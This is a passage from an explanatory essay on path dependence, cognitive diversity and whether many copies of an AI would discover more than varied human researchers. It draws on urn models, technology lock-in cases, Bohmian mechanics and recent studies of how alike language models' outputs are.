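If we treat the smarter group as making ten times as many independent attempts at each idea as an ordinary research community, Clancy's formula gives a (1 − p)^200 chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years, instead of (1 − p)^20. Here p is the ordinary community's chance of discovering the idea in a given year.

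| Ordinary chance of finding the idea each year | Unfound after 20 years | Unfound with ten times as many independent attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 2% | 67% | 2% |
| 3% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 12% | practically 0% |

The smarter group gains most on ideas in the middle of the table. Ordinary researchers will probably find the important and obvious ideas anyway, so the smarter group mostly finds those sooner. Both groups will probably miss the very obscure ideas. If the smarter group put all its extra attempts into problems that already looked important, as human researchers tend to do, its chance of finding the obscure ideas wouldn't improve at all.

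The table also assumes that each attempt has its own chance of success. If there is a 30% chance that every attempt shares a blind spot that hides the idea, the figure in the last column for a 2% idea rises from 2% to about 31%. Even a thousand times as many attempts would only lower it to 30%. If ten teams all assume that a bacterium survives by pumping out the drug, when it actually survives by lying dormant, they will all fail for the same reason. Ten copies of the same AI might easily share a mistake in this way.

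## How early choices steer later science and technology

Ten teams studying the bacterium may all look in the same place only because earlier researchers looked there first. This is called path dependence, and its standard model is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya.

Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, put it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. The first ball has a 1/2 chance of being red. If it is, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. The chance of four reds in a row is

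1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

A fair coin lands heads four times in a row only one time in 16.

Early draws matter far more than late ones. The first draw moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw can't change the share by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The share therefore settles down, but before the first draw, it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0% and 100%. If the first four draws are all red, the chance that blue will end up in the majority is only 1 in 32.

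If the colours are two approaches to a scientific problem, and each new researcher copies a randomly chosen predecessor, the field will end up with a stable preference that came from the luck of the first few choices. A newcomer might easily assume there was a good reason for it. But in the urn neither colour is better and nobody looks before drawing, whereas real researchers do compare approaches.

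### Arthur's competing technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), describes a model in which people compare their options but luck still decides the outcome. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses whatever is best for them at that moment.

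Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that they become more valuable as more people use them. This may be because manufacturers learn from experience, or because users benefit from having the same thing. A railway, for example, gets more out of a track gauge if connecting railways use it too, as *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, points out. For a buyer who naturally prefers A,

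payoff from A = a + r × (number of people using A)

payoff from B = b + r × (number of people using B)

where a is larger than b. She will switch to B if its lead is greater than (a − b)/r. If her preference is worth five points and each user adds one point, she switches when B is six users ahead. Buyers who prefer B switch to A in the same way.

At first, one technology's lead over the other goes up or down by one at random with each buyer. Once either technology is six buyers ahead, which takes 36 buyers on average, every later buyer chooses it, an outcome called lock-in.

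The worse technology can win. Suppose A's fans prefer it by 20 points, while B's fans prefer B by only five. If everyone ends up with the same technology, A is better for the group as a whole. But B will still win about 22% of the time, by getting 21 users ahead before A gets six ahead.

The result depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric dams become more expensive as the best sites run out, so they become less attractive as more are built. In Arthur's model, two technologies like this split the market about evenly, whatever order the buyers arrive in.

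Arthur defines the "small events" that decide the winner as whatever the observer doesn't know about, such as the order in which people buy. Someone who knew that order could work out the winner in advance. The outcome is therefore contingent, and most observers can't predict it, but it may still be determined.

IIASA, the research institute that issued the 1983 paper, says Arthur needed six years and 14 rewrites to publish the work in a journal. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), became famous. But the economists Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the buyers in his examples have to be remarkably short-sighted. In one example, the first buyer gets 10 points from A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice once more than thirty people have adopted it. If the buyers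 knew this and expected a large market, they could all choose B from the start. A company that owned B could also pay the first buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones.

We would expect more intelligent buyers to have this kind of foresight, but it helps them only if they know how good B will become.

### The QWERTY keyboard

In 1985, the economist Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of path dependence. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that his machine's typing bars would jam less often. The Remington company made about a thousand typewriters with this layout, typists learned it, and other manufacturers copied it.

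August Dvorak designed a rival to the QWERTY layout in the 1930s. David repeated the claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. On his account, people kept using QWERTY because nobody learned Dvorak's layout while machines that used it were scarce, and those machines stayed scarce because nobody learned it.

Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this story in 1990. Much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a poorly controlled US Navy study in the 1940s, in which Dvorak himself may have been involved. In a 1956 study for the US government, Earle Strong found that typists who switched to Dvorak needed about a month of daily training to regain their old speed. They then improved less than QWERTY typists who received extra training. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias, so his study doesn't settle which layout is better either.

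Most computers now let people change their keyboard layout in a few clicks, but hardly anyone does. Switching means relearning how to type, yet many professional typists would surely have made the effort if the gain were as large as David suggested. QWERTY is good evidence that an early choice can last for 150 years, but it does little to show that the choice did much harm.

### Which errors a smarter agent could avoid

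Liebowitz and Margolis think people confuse three claims about path dependence, which they call its three degrees.

| Degree | What happened | Could a smarter agent have done better? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | An early choice lasted, but it was as good as any other | No, because there was no error |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Not without new information |
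| Third | The choice was worse than a feasible alternative, and the information to see this was available | Yes, if it could act on the information |

Driving on the left rather than the right is a first-degree case. Many people believe that when the VHS video format beat Sony's Betamax, it was a third-degree case, in which buyers got stuck with the worse format.

Liebowitz and Margolis give a different account. Sony started selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but its first cassettes held only an hour of video. VHS used a larger cassette, which could hold more tape. RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, and within months VHS began to outsell Betamax. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football matches, so they chose VHS despite Sony's head start.

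Suppose two research groups, one more intelligent than the other, must each choose one strain of a bacterium and then spend three years developing tools that work only on that strain. If an old paper shows that one of the strains lacks the main form of resistance, the more intelligent group is more likely to notice the paper and avoid that strain. If nobody has done the experiment that would reveal this, the more intelligent group may well choose the wrong strain, and the other group may choose the right one by luck.

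Whether an error is foreseeable depends partly on how well people reason. A smarter group might infer the strain's defect from scattered results that nobody else had connected, or spend a week on a quick comparison before committing itself. But greater intelligence can make an error foreseeable only if some evidence already exists or the group can get it with little effort.

Knowing about an error may not be enough to escape it. A better telephone system is useless if only one person has it, because that person has nobody to call. And if switching costs more than it gains, the most intelligent choice is to stay with the worse technology.

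### Reactors designed for submarines

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this design, though considered inferior to others, dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. When a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, light water had a large head start.

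Gas-cooled reactors at first seemed ready to dominate civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, in a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, write that Britain and France tried for 15 years to make gas-graphite reactors the world's standard. The French sold the last one in 1967, and by the end of 1975 Canada's heavy-water design was the only potential competitor to light water.

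It is hard to know whether the world chose badly in adopting light-water reactors, because no other design has received as much money or practice. Britain continued with gas cooling, and the results were not encouraging. Its Dungeness B power station, begun in 1965, first generated electricity in 1983. Gas-cooled reactors might have become excellent after another thirty years of investment, but nobody could have known that in the 1950s.

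If choosing light-water reactors was a mistake, it was mostly a second-degree one. The Navy needed a compact reactor for a submarine, and light water served it well. A more intelligent Navy would probably have made the same choice, because it wasn't trying to find the cheapest source of electricity for cities.

### The hardware lottery

Machine learning provides an example closer to scientific discovery. Hooker (2020) describes a research idea as winning the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

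Her main example is deep neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI. They consist of many layers of simple units, and a computer adjusts the connections between them as it learns from examples. By Hooker's account, researchers invented backpropagation, a method for calculating those adjustments, in 1963, then reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988. Most of the other necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but deep networks were not widely accepted as a promising direction until about three decades later.

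Hooker mainly blames the hardware. The processors in ordinary computers were good at running complicated instructions one after another, but a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for uses such as video games, happened to be good at this. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, Hooker writes, another team solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

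Until the mid-1990s, many AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited programs made of logical rules but made neural networks awkward to build.

The case of neural networks doesn't fit neatly into any one degree of path dependence. Their supporters were already arguing in the 1980s that the networks would need hardware that could do many calculations at once. But they couldn't prove that such hardware would pay off, and without a large market few companies could afford to develop the chips. Even in 2020, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop. A smarter researcher in 1985 might have been more certain about neural networks, but she would still have needed someone to pay for the hardware.

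The lottery probably explains only part of the delay. If computing power doubled every two years, it increased more than ten-thousandfold between 1985 and 2012. A specialised chip that was a hundred times better than an ordinary one would have provided the same gain as about 13 years of that progress, roughly half of the wait. Researchers also needed large collections of labelled images, which hardly existed before the internet.

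Neural networks eventually succeeded, so the hardware only delayed them. Hooker worries more about ideas that have yet to succeed, such as capsule networks, which aim to help computers recognise an object when it is rotated. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for conventional neural networks. Researchers therefore have trouble testing them at a large scale, and nobody knows how good they could become.

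The large language models released since Hooker's essay are also deep networks that run on such chips. Their success shows that this path was a good one, but it doesn't show whether another would have been better.

A smarter agent might escape a hardware lottery by making chips easier to design. Hooker mentions early experiments in which an AI program helped decide where to place the parts of a chip. But design is only part of the cost of a new chip. A chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017.

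### Whether physics could have been different

All of these examples are technologies. Engineers can choose which kind of reactor to build, but not how uranium nuclei split. Path dependence would matter much more if it also affected what scientists believe about the world.

In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Ian Hacking tests for inevitability by asking whether any successful investigation would reach the same results as ours. He sets aside the fact that people might have failed at science, so a civilisation that never studied physics, or whose physics doesn't work, doesn't count as an alternative.

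Hacking's main example of someone who thinks the results could have been different is Andrew Pickering, who wrote *Constructing Quarks* (1984), a history of particle physics. Physicists now believe that protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called quarks. Pickering thinks that if physicists had kept using older kinds of equipment, they could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks. Weinberg, whom Kinzel presents as Pickering's opposite, believed that reality would lead physicists towards the same final theory wherever they started.

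Hacking also suggested how science could become path-dependent. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes his idea that scientists gradually adjust theories, instruments and methods of analysis to fit each other. They use instruments to test theories, but they also use theories to decide whether the instruments are working properly. The system can then become very stable, and it might have stabilised differently if scientists had started with other instruments.

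Vaccines and lasers also work outside the laboratories where people developed them, which is a problem for this argument. Hacking answers that we make parts of the world more like a laboratory, for example by purifying materials and controlling temperatures. This is true of lasers, but vaccines have to work in people who eat badly, sleep too little and catch other diseases. Reality seems to restrict which theories succeed more than the adjustment of instruments alone would suggest.

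*Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), edited by Soler, Trizio and Pickering, brought philosophers, historians and sociologists together to discuss the problem. Léna Soler had already made Hacking's question more precise. By Kinzel's account, she thinks a serious challenge to inevitability requires an alternative science that is as successful as ours but can't be reconciled with it. The question is then whether the two would eventually converge, and how long this would take.

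*Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* divides the challenge into two claims: that incompatible but equally successful accounts of the same subject are possible, and that history could have led to one of them. Pickering can't easily establish the first claim, because nobody has produced a successful physics without quarks. But an alternative to quantum mechanics already exists.

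### Cushing's alternative quantum theory

In the standard Copenhagen view of quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s, a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed instead that a particle always has a definite position and that a wave guides its motion. Wolfgang Pauli raised an objection that de Broglie couldn't fully answer, and de Broglie soon gave up the idea. David Bohm rediscovered and completed it in 1952.

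Bohm's theory keeps the standard equation for the wave, ψ, and adds an equation for the particle. In the simplest case,

velocity of the particle = (ħ/m) × the imaginary part of (∇ψ/ψ)

where m is the particle's mass, ħ is a constant of nature and ∇ψ measures how the wave changes from place to place. When a particle meets a barrier with two slits, the wave goes through both slits, while the particle goes through one and follows the wave. The particle's starting position fully determines where it will land, but nobody can know the starting position exactly. If the starting positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, the equation ensures that the later positions do too. The theory therefore predicts the same pattern on the screen as standard quantum mechanics.

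In a 1994 book, the physicist and philosopher James Cushing argued that physicists could have put these pieces together in the late 1920s. If they had, Bohm's theory might have become the standard one, and physicists might later have rejected the Copenhagen view as needlessly strange. Cushing thought the Copenhagen view won largely because it came first, rather than because the evidence favoured it.

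Intelligent people helped keep de Broglie's theory out of mainstream physics. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took as showing that no such theory could work. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out a gap in the argument in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed, and the gap became widely known only after John Bell criticised the proof in 1966. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, this was an avoidable error, since a careful reader could have found the gap. A community of much smarter physicists might have found it within weeks.

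One objection to Cushing is that the two theories make the same predictions. If a "result" means a successful equation or a correct prediction, physicists would have reached the same results either way, and only their interpretation would have been different. But the theories also disagree about what the world is like, so they can't both be right. In Bohm's theory, everything that happens follows from earlier conditions, whereas on the Copenhagen view some events are truly random.

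In *Contingent and Inevitable Elements of Quantum Mechanics*, Cairns (2021) uses Cushing's case to argue that the two sides often don't contradict each other, because they don't specify which elements of science they mean. Someone can consistently believe that the predictions of quantum mechanics were inevitable but that the standard account of what happens between measurements was not.

Whether the two theories are equally successful is also debatable. In Bohm's theory, an action in one place can instantly affect a particle far away, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. Supporters have extended the theory to some processes in which particles appear and disappear, but most physicists find the standard approach much easier to use for such processes. This may be because the standard approach really is better, or because thousands of people have spent a century improving it.

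Two theories that make the same predictions can lead to different discoveries. Bell was impressed by Bohm's theory and wondered whether every theory of its kind had to include instant influences. In 1964 he proved that any theory with definite hidden properties and no such influences must disagree with quantum mechanics in certain experiments. His theorem later became important in quantum cryptography. If physicists had taken de Broglie's idea more seriously in 1927, they might have found the theorem decades earlier.

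But more than one route may lead to the same discovery. Deutsch arrived at quantum computers partly by thinking about the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Richard Feynman reached a similar idea without relying on that interpretation, by asking how a computer could simulate quantum physics.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

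Bohm's theory is an alternative that physicists know about. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that there are probably others that nobody has thought of yet. He pointed out that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, even though another theory that hadn't occurred to them fitted the evidence just as well.

One of Stanford's examples is Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that every part of the body gave off tiny particles that collected in the reproductive organs and passed to the next generation. On this theory, a child has her mother's nose because the mother's nose gave off some of those particles. Darwin doesn't seem to have considered that the mother's nose and the child's nose might both come from the same inherited material, with neither causing the other. That idea is much closer to what biologists now believe,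 and Darwin's cousin Francis Galton was already developing a similar theory.

Stanford's argument is a problem for anyone who reaches a conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose a group has three equally likely explanations for the bacterium's resistance and thinks there is a 70% chance that one of them is right. The other 30% belongs to explanations nobody has thought of. If the group's experiments rule out two of the three, along with unknown explanations that account for two-thirds of that 30%, the remaining explanation still has only a 70% chance of being right, though a group that forgot about the unknown explanations would be certain of it.

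One objection is that today's scientists are better placed than Darwin was. There are far more of them, they have better instruments, and they can search the possibilities more thoroughly, so his failure is weak evidence of what ten thousand geneticists would miss. Stanford has replied that modern science may be worse at exploring radical alternatives, because researchers depend on grants and their colleagues' approval. Nobody has a good way to measure which effect is larger.

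Even if Stanford is right, his examples only partly support the view that the results of science are contingent. We only know that Darwin missed an alternative because other people thought of it later. The same must be true of all Stanford's historical examples, since he couldn't cite an alternative that was still unknown. They are evidence that able people can miss an idea for a long time, but not that a successful science could miss it forever.

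Greater intelligence might help more with this than with most kinds of path dependence, because a better mind could presumably think of more alternatives. But Darwin was very good at coming up with explanations, and he missed this one despite having most of the relevant evidence.

### Different routes and different results

Aylward notes in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* that a believer in inevitability can accept that scientists might have used different methods and found different applications. Such a believer would still deny that a successful science could do without things like genes and electrons.

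Scientists can reach the same result by different routes. Einstein abandoned nearly correct equations for gravity, then returned to them about three years later. The history of gravitational waves may offer another example. Around 1970 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected far more of these waves than theory allowed, and most physicists eventually rejected his claim. The sociologist Harry Collins argues, in a study that Kinzel discusses, that it would also have been reasonable to accept it. If physicists had accepted it, they would almost certainly have discovered the error by now, because detectors have since become sensitive enough to record much weaker waves, as they first did in 2015.

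A small change to Pólya's urn shows why convergence can still take a very long time. The urn starts with five blue balls and one red, as if blue had been lucky in the first four draws. Each blue draw adds one more blue ball, but each red draw adds slightly more than one red (fractions of a ball are allowed). Red now represents the more fruitful approach, and its share always tends toward 100% in the long run. This is roughly how Weinberg imagined the pull of reality.

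The time this takes depends on how much better red is. If every draw goes as it would on average, then:

| Added for each red ball drawn | Size of the urn when red catches up |
| --- | --- |
| 2 balls | about 50 balls |
| 1.5 balls | about 250 balls |
| 1.1 balls | about 100 million balls |

If each ball is a research project, a much better approach will overcome a bad start within a few hundred projects. One that is 10% better will also win eventually, but the blue approach might dominate for the lifetime of a civilisation.

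Draws from the urn are blind, but an intelligent researcher could compare the two approaches and deliberately choose red. She would notice a large difference quickly, but a 10% difference might take hundreds of projects to detect, and she would have to keep funding the unpopular approach until then.

Hacking's requirement that the alternative be equally successful is therefore stricter than the question about intelligence needs. The historian Peter Bowler thinks that without *On the Origin of Species*, biologists would have spent the late nineteenth century believing that evolution progresses towards a goal. As Kinzel notes, he doesn't claim that this biology would have been as good as ours. Wallace had also thought of natural selection, so Bowler may exaggerate the effect of losing Darwin's book. But if a group spends thirty years on a worse theory, a less intelligent rival could overtake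 it in that time, even if the group eventually reaches the same result.

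## Many researchers, many copies and the range of ideas

If an AI is a program, anyone with enough computers can copy it, so one brilliant AI could quickly become a million. Whether these copies would discover more than a varied population of less able researchers depends on how much the copies' blind spots overlap.

As in the earlier model of two minds, a researcher's framework either contains the answer to a problem or doesn't. If each of n frameworks has a 50% chance of containing it, and the frameworks are independent, then

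chance that at least one contains the answer = 1 − 0.5^n

Five independent frameworks give 97%. Five copies of one framework give 50%, and so do a million copies.

Greater ability only partly makes up for this. If the brilliant mind's framework has an 80% chance of containing the answer, a million copies of that mind share the framework and have the same 80% chance. Three ordinary researchers with independent frameworks, each with a 50% chance of containing the answer, have a combined chance of 87.5%.

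The copies may still find answers sooner. Suppose their framework is no better than anyone else's, but they find any answer it contains within a day, whereas five ordinary researchers need ten years. Given a hundred problems, the copies would solve about fifty on the first day and none after that. The ordinary researchers would take ten years to solve about 97.

Real researchers are less independent than this because they read the same textbooks. If there is a 20% chance that a shared assumption keeps all five from finding the answer, and each still has a 50% chance overall, the group's chance falls from 97% to 79%.

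### Varied groups against the best individuals

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search around a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher follows a rule of three numbers. A searcher with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three jumps helps. In a group, each searcher starts where the last one stopped, and the group stops when no searcher can find a higher value.

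Hong and Page ranked every possible rule by how well it did alone. They then compared groups of the best searchers with groups chosen at random:

| Group size and largest number allowed in a rule | Best searchers | Random searchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 searchers, numbers up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 searchers, numbers up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 searchers, numbers up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

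The random groups won because the best searchers had similar rules and tended to get stuck in the same places.

But the best searchers were hardly better than the worst. In one run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so we can infer little about how ordinary researchers would fare against a superintelligence. The mathematician Abigail Thompson points out in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that a searcher that checked every point would always find the highest value, and no group could beat it.

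Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that:

- no searcher ever makes a solution worse;
- no searcher can always find the best solution alone;
- whenever a solution isn't the best, somebody in the pool can improve it;
- one searcher is better than all the others.

They concluded that, for some group size, a random group will beat a group of the best individuals picked from a large enough crowd.

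Thompson found an error in the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial. In her example, each roll of a die picks one of six searchers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick each searcher at least once, and the theorem's assumptions ensure that all six together always succeed. If she instead rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best picks, they will all be copies of the single best searcher, which sometimes fails, and in this model fifty copies do no better than one. Employers don't hire fifty people from six applicants, so she thinks the theorem is irrelevant to choosing staff.

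She is right about staff, but people can make fifty copies of the best program, so the theorem's assumption about cloning is more realistic for AI than for people. The assumption that somebody can always improve the solution is a bigger problem here. It guarantees that the varied group already has every idea it needs, and Deutsch says nobody can guarantee that.

Thompson also doubted that variety explained the simulation's results. The groups she built to be as varied as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

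### When sharing everything is a mistake

Researchers who start with different ideas may not keep them for long if they hear about each other's results every day. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with.

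Communities in which everyone heard from everyone agreed sooner, but communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two neighbours, were more likely to settle on the better method. If the new method happens to give poor results for a while, a fully connected community may abandon it all at once, and then nobody collects the results that would have corrected the mistake. In a ring, the poor results spread slowly, so some scientists are still testing the new method when its results improve.

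Zollman later gave the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the early 1980s and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's study, someone might have found the bacteria decades earlier.

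Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, little data, or only a small difference between the methods. Otherwise, sharing everything is better. A million copies running quick computer experiments would soon have so much data that a little bad luck wouldn't matter. But if they were all waiting for the same laboratory culture, they would be relying on one result, and if it were misleading, they might all abandon the right explanation at once.

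Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found a similar effect in people. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), participants mixed ingredients in a computer game to make a remedy for a virus. Two separate lines of mixtures led to better remedies, and players could make the best ones only by combining products from both. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best, so everyone tended to end up on the same line. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more variety, and some of them made complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

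But Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward combinations. If one line had led straight to the best remedy, copying the leader would have been the fastest way to reach it. We don't know which kind of game most scientific problems resemble.

### AI and the topics scientists choose

The largest study of how AI has affected the range of research is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

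Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Some of this may be because more ambitious scientists adopt new tools, but the differences in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

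To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of papers with positions p and average position c,

knowledge extent = the largest distance between any p and c

The AI papers had a knowledge extent 4.63% smaller than the others. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that scientists use AI where there is already a lot of data. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare this to "collective hill-climbing", in which everyone takes the same route up the same popular mountain and nobody looks for a higher one.

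They also found that papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than papers citing an ordinary one, but cited each other 22% less.

The result is weaker evidence of narrowing than the title suggests. Papers that use AI share a method and mention it in their abstracts, so we would expect them to lie closer together than papers using every other method. It would be fairer to compare them with papers that use another popular tool, such as electron microscopes. The study also compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI and science without it. Science as a whole may cover as much ground as before if AI papers are mostly extra work. Its range shrinks only if they replace more unusual projects. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data come from before large language models.

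*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, although this depends on how researchers use it. Papers can be more novel than earlier work and still become more like each other. If every restaurant in a city adds the same new spice to its soup, each soup is more unusual than last year's, but the soups are more alike. The novelty measures are also indirect, because they capture only the published record.

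### How similar language models' ideas are

Language models raise a more direct concern, since they can suggest the ideas themselves. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than seventy models a hundred open-ended requests from real users and collected fifty responses to each request from every model. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They used an embedding model to score how similar the responses were, on a scale where 1 means that the model detects no difference between two texts.

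When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models described time as a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that these scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words, even when they contain different ideas. When they compared only answers with different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. The average similarity between some pairs of models is therefore about what we would expect if their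 answers contained different ideas.

Some of the convergence is real, though. Even with settings meant to increase variety, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8, compared with between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the metaphors, the river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the answers they collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of a set of the original answers.

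Nobody has measured how often people would say the same thing. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but abandoned it as a comparison because they suspected most participants had used a language model.

One study, of college admissions essays, does include people. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, researchers compared more than 2,000 essays and found that each extra human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each extra AI essay, and that the gap grew as they added more essays. But applicants have different lives to write about, an advantage they wouldn't have when explaining antibiotic resistance.

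For discovery, a model's most common answer matters less than whether unusual answers ever appear. If a model gives a certain idea 1% of the time, fifty independent attempts have a 39% chance of producing it, and a thousand attempts are almost certain to. A million copies would probably produce any idea that has a chance of more than a few in a million. They would then have to recognise it among a million answers, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but hard for a theory of ageing.

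### More papers without more progress

A wide range of ideas won't do much good if nobody notices the good ones. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that science already produces far more papers than it can use. The number published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the "production-progress paradox", and they think AI is likely to make it worse.

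Some of their evidence comes from Nobel Prizes. In one survey, scientists rated prize-winning discoveries from the 1980s as about as important as those from the 1910s, despite the enormous growth in the number of researchers. Another analysis found that the share of prizes awarded for work from the previous twenty years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. That fall could also mean that great discoveries are coming faster, because the number of prizes is fixed and more discoveries would then have to wait for one.

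Kapoor and Narayanan think the slowdown has more to do with limited attention than with a shortage of easy discoveries, because new fields keep bringing new ones. Suppose a biologist can read 200 papers a year. If her field publishes 2,000, she can read one in ten, but if AI helps it publish 20,000, she can read only one in a hundred. She will probably choose papers by famous people on familiar subjects, so a strange new idea is less likely to be noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

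They also worry about errors, since machine learning had led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI. And they worry that AI could keep a bad theory in use for longer by making its predictions better. An astronomer who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth could train a neural network to predict where the planets will appear, and the predictions might be so accurate that she never felt the need for a better theory.

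These are good reasons to doubt that more papers mean more discoveries, but weaker reasons to doubt what a superintelligence could do, because Kapoor and Narayanan mainly discuss tools like those of 2025, used by human scientists in today's universities. A machine that could read and understand all 20,000 papers wouldn't have the biologist's problem.

### Whether machines could be made more varied

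A developer who worries that a million copies will think alike could try training some on different data, giving others unusual assumptions, and keeping groups from seeing each other's results until they have made some progress. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page about Hao and colleagues' study, calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise" that can also gather new kinds of observations.

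Simply asking a model for variety has mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the variety of the answers more than tripled. But when a language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, possibly by chance. The most common idea became less dominant, falling from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the model could classify. So the prompts seem to have changed the wording more than the ideas.

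Developers can also vary an assumption more easily if they know about it. Suppose every copy assumes that the bacterium survives by pumping out the drug. A developer who notices this can tell half of them to assume that the pumps don't matter. But she won't think of changing an assumption that she shares with the copies. Training models on different data might vary such hidden assumptions by accident, but training a new model costs far more than copying an old one.

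AI could also revisit neglected ideas much faster than people can. Suppose one of a thousand abandoned hypotheses is right. If a scientist needs a year to examine each, few people would fund the search. An AI that needs an hour for each would finish in six weeks. It would have routinely revisited Palmer's ulcer study, and might have identified the stain as a possible problem. But if each hypothesis also needs a six-week culture and the laboratory can grow only one at a time, the search will take 115 years.

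Finally, an AI doesn't need an academic career. Peter Higgs said that he wouldn't get an academic job today because universities wouldn't consider him productive enough. An AI could spend the equivalent of forty years on an unfashionable problem without publishing anything. This could be a large advantage, but only if the people paying for the computers allow it, and they may prefer quick results too.

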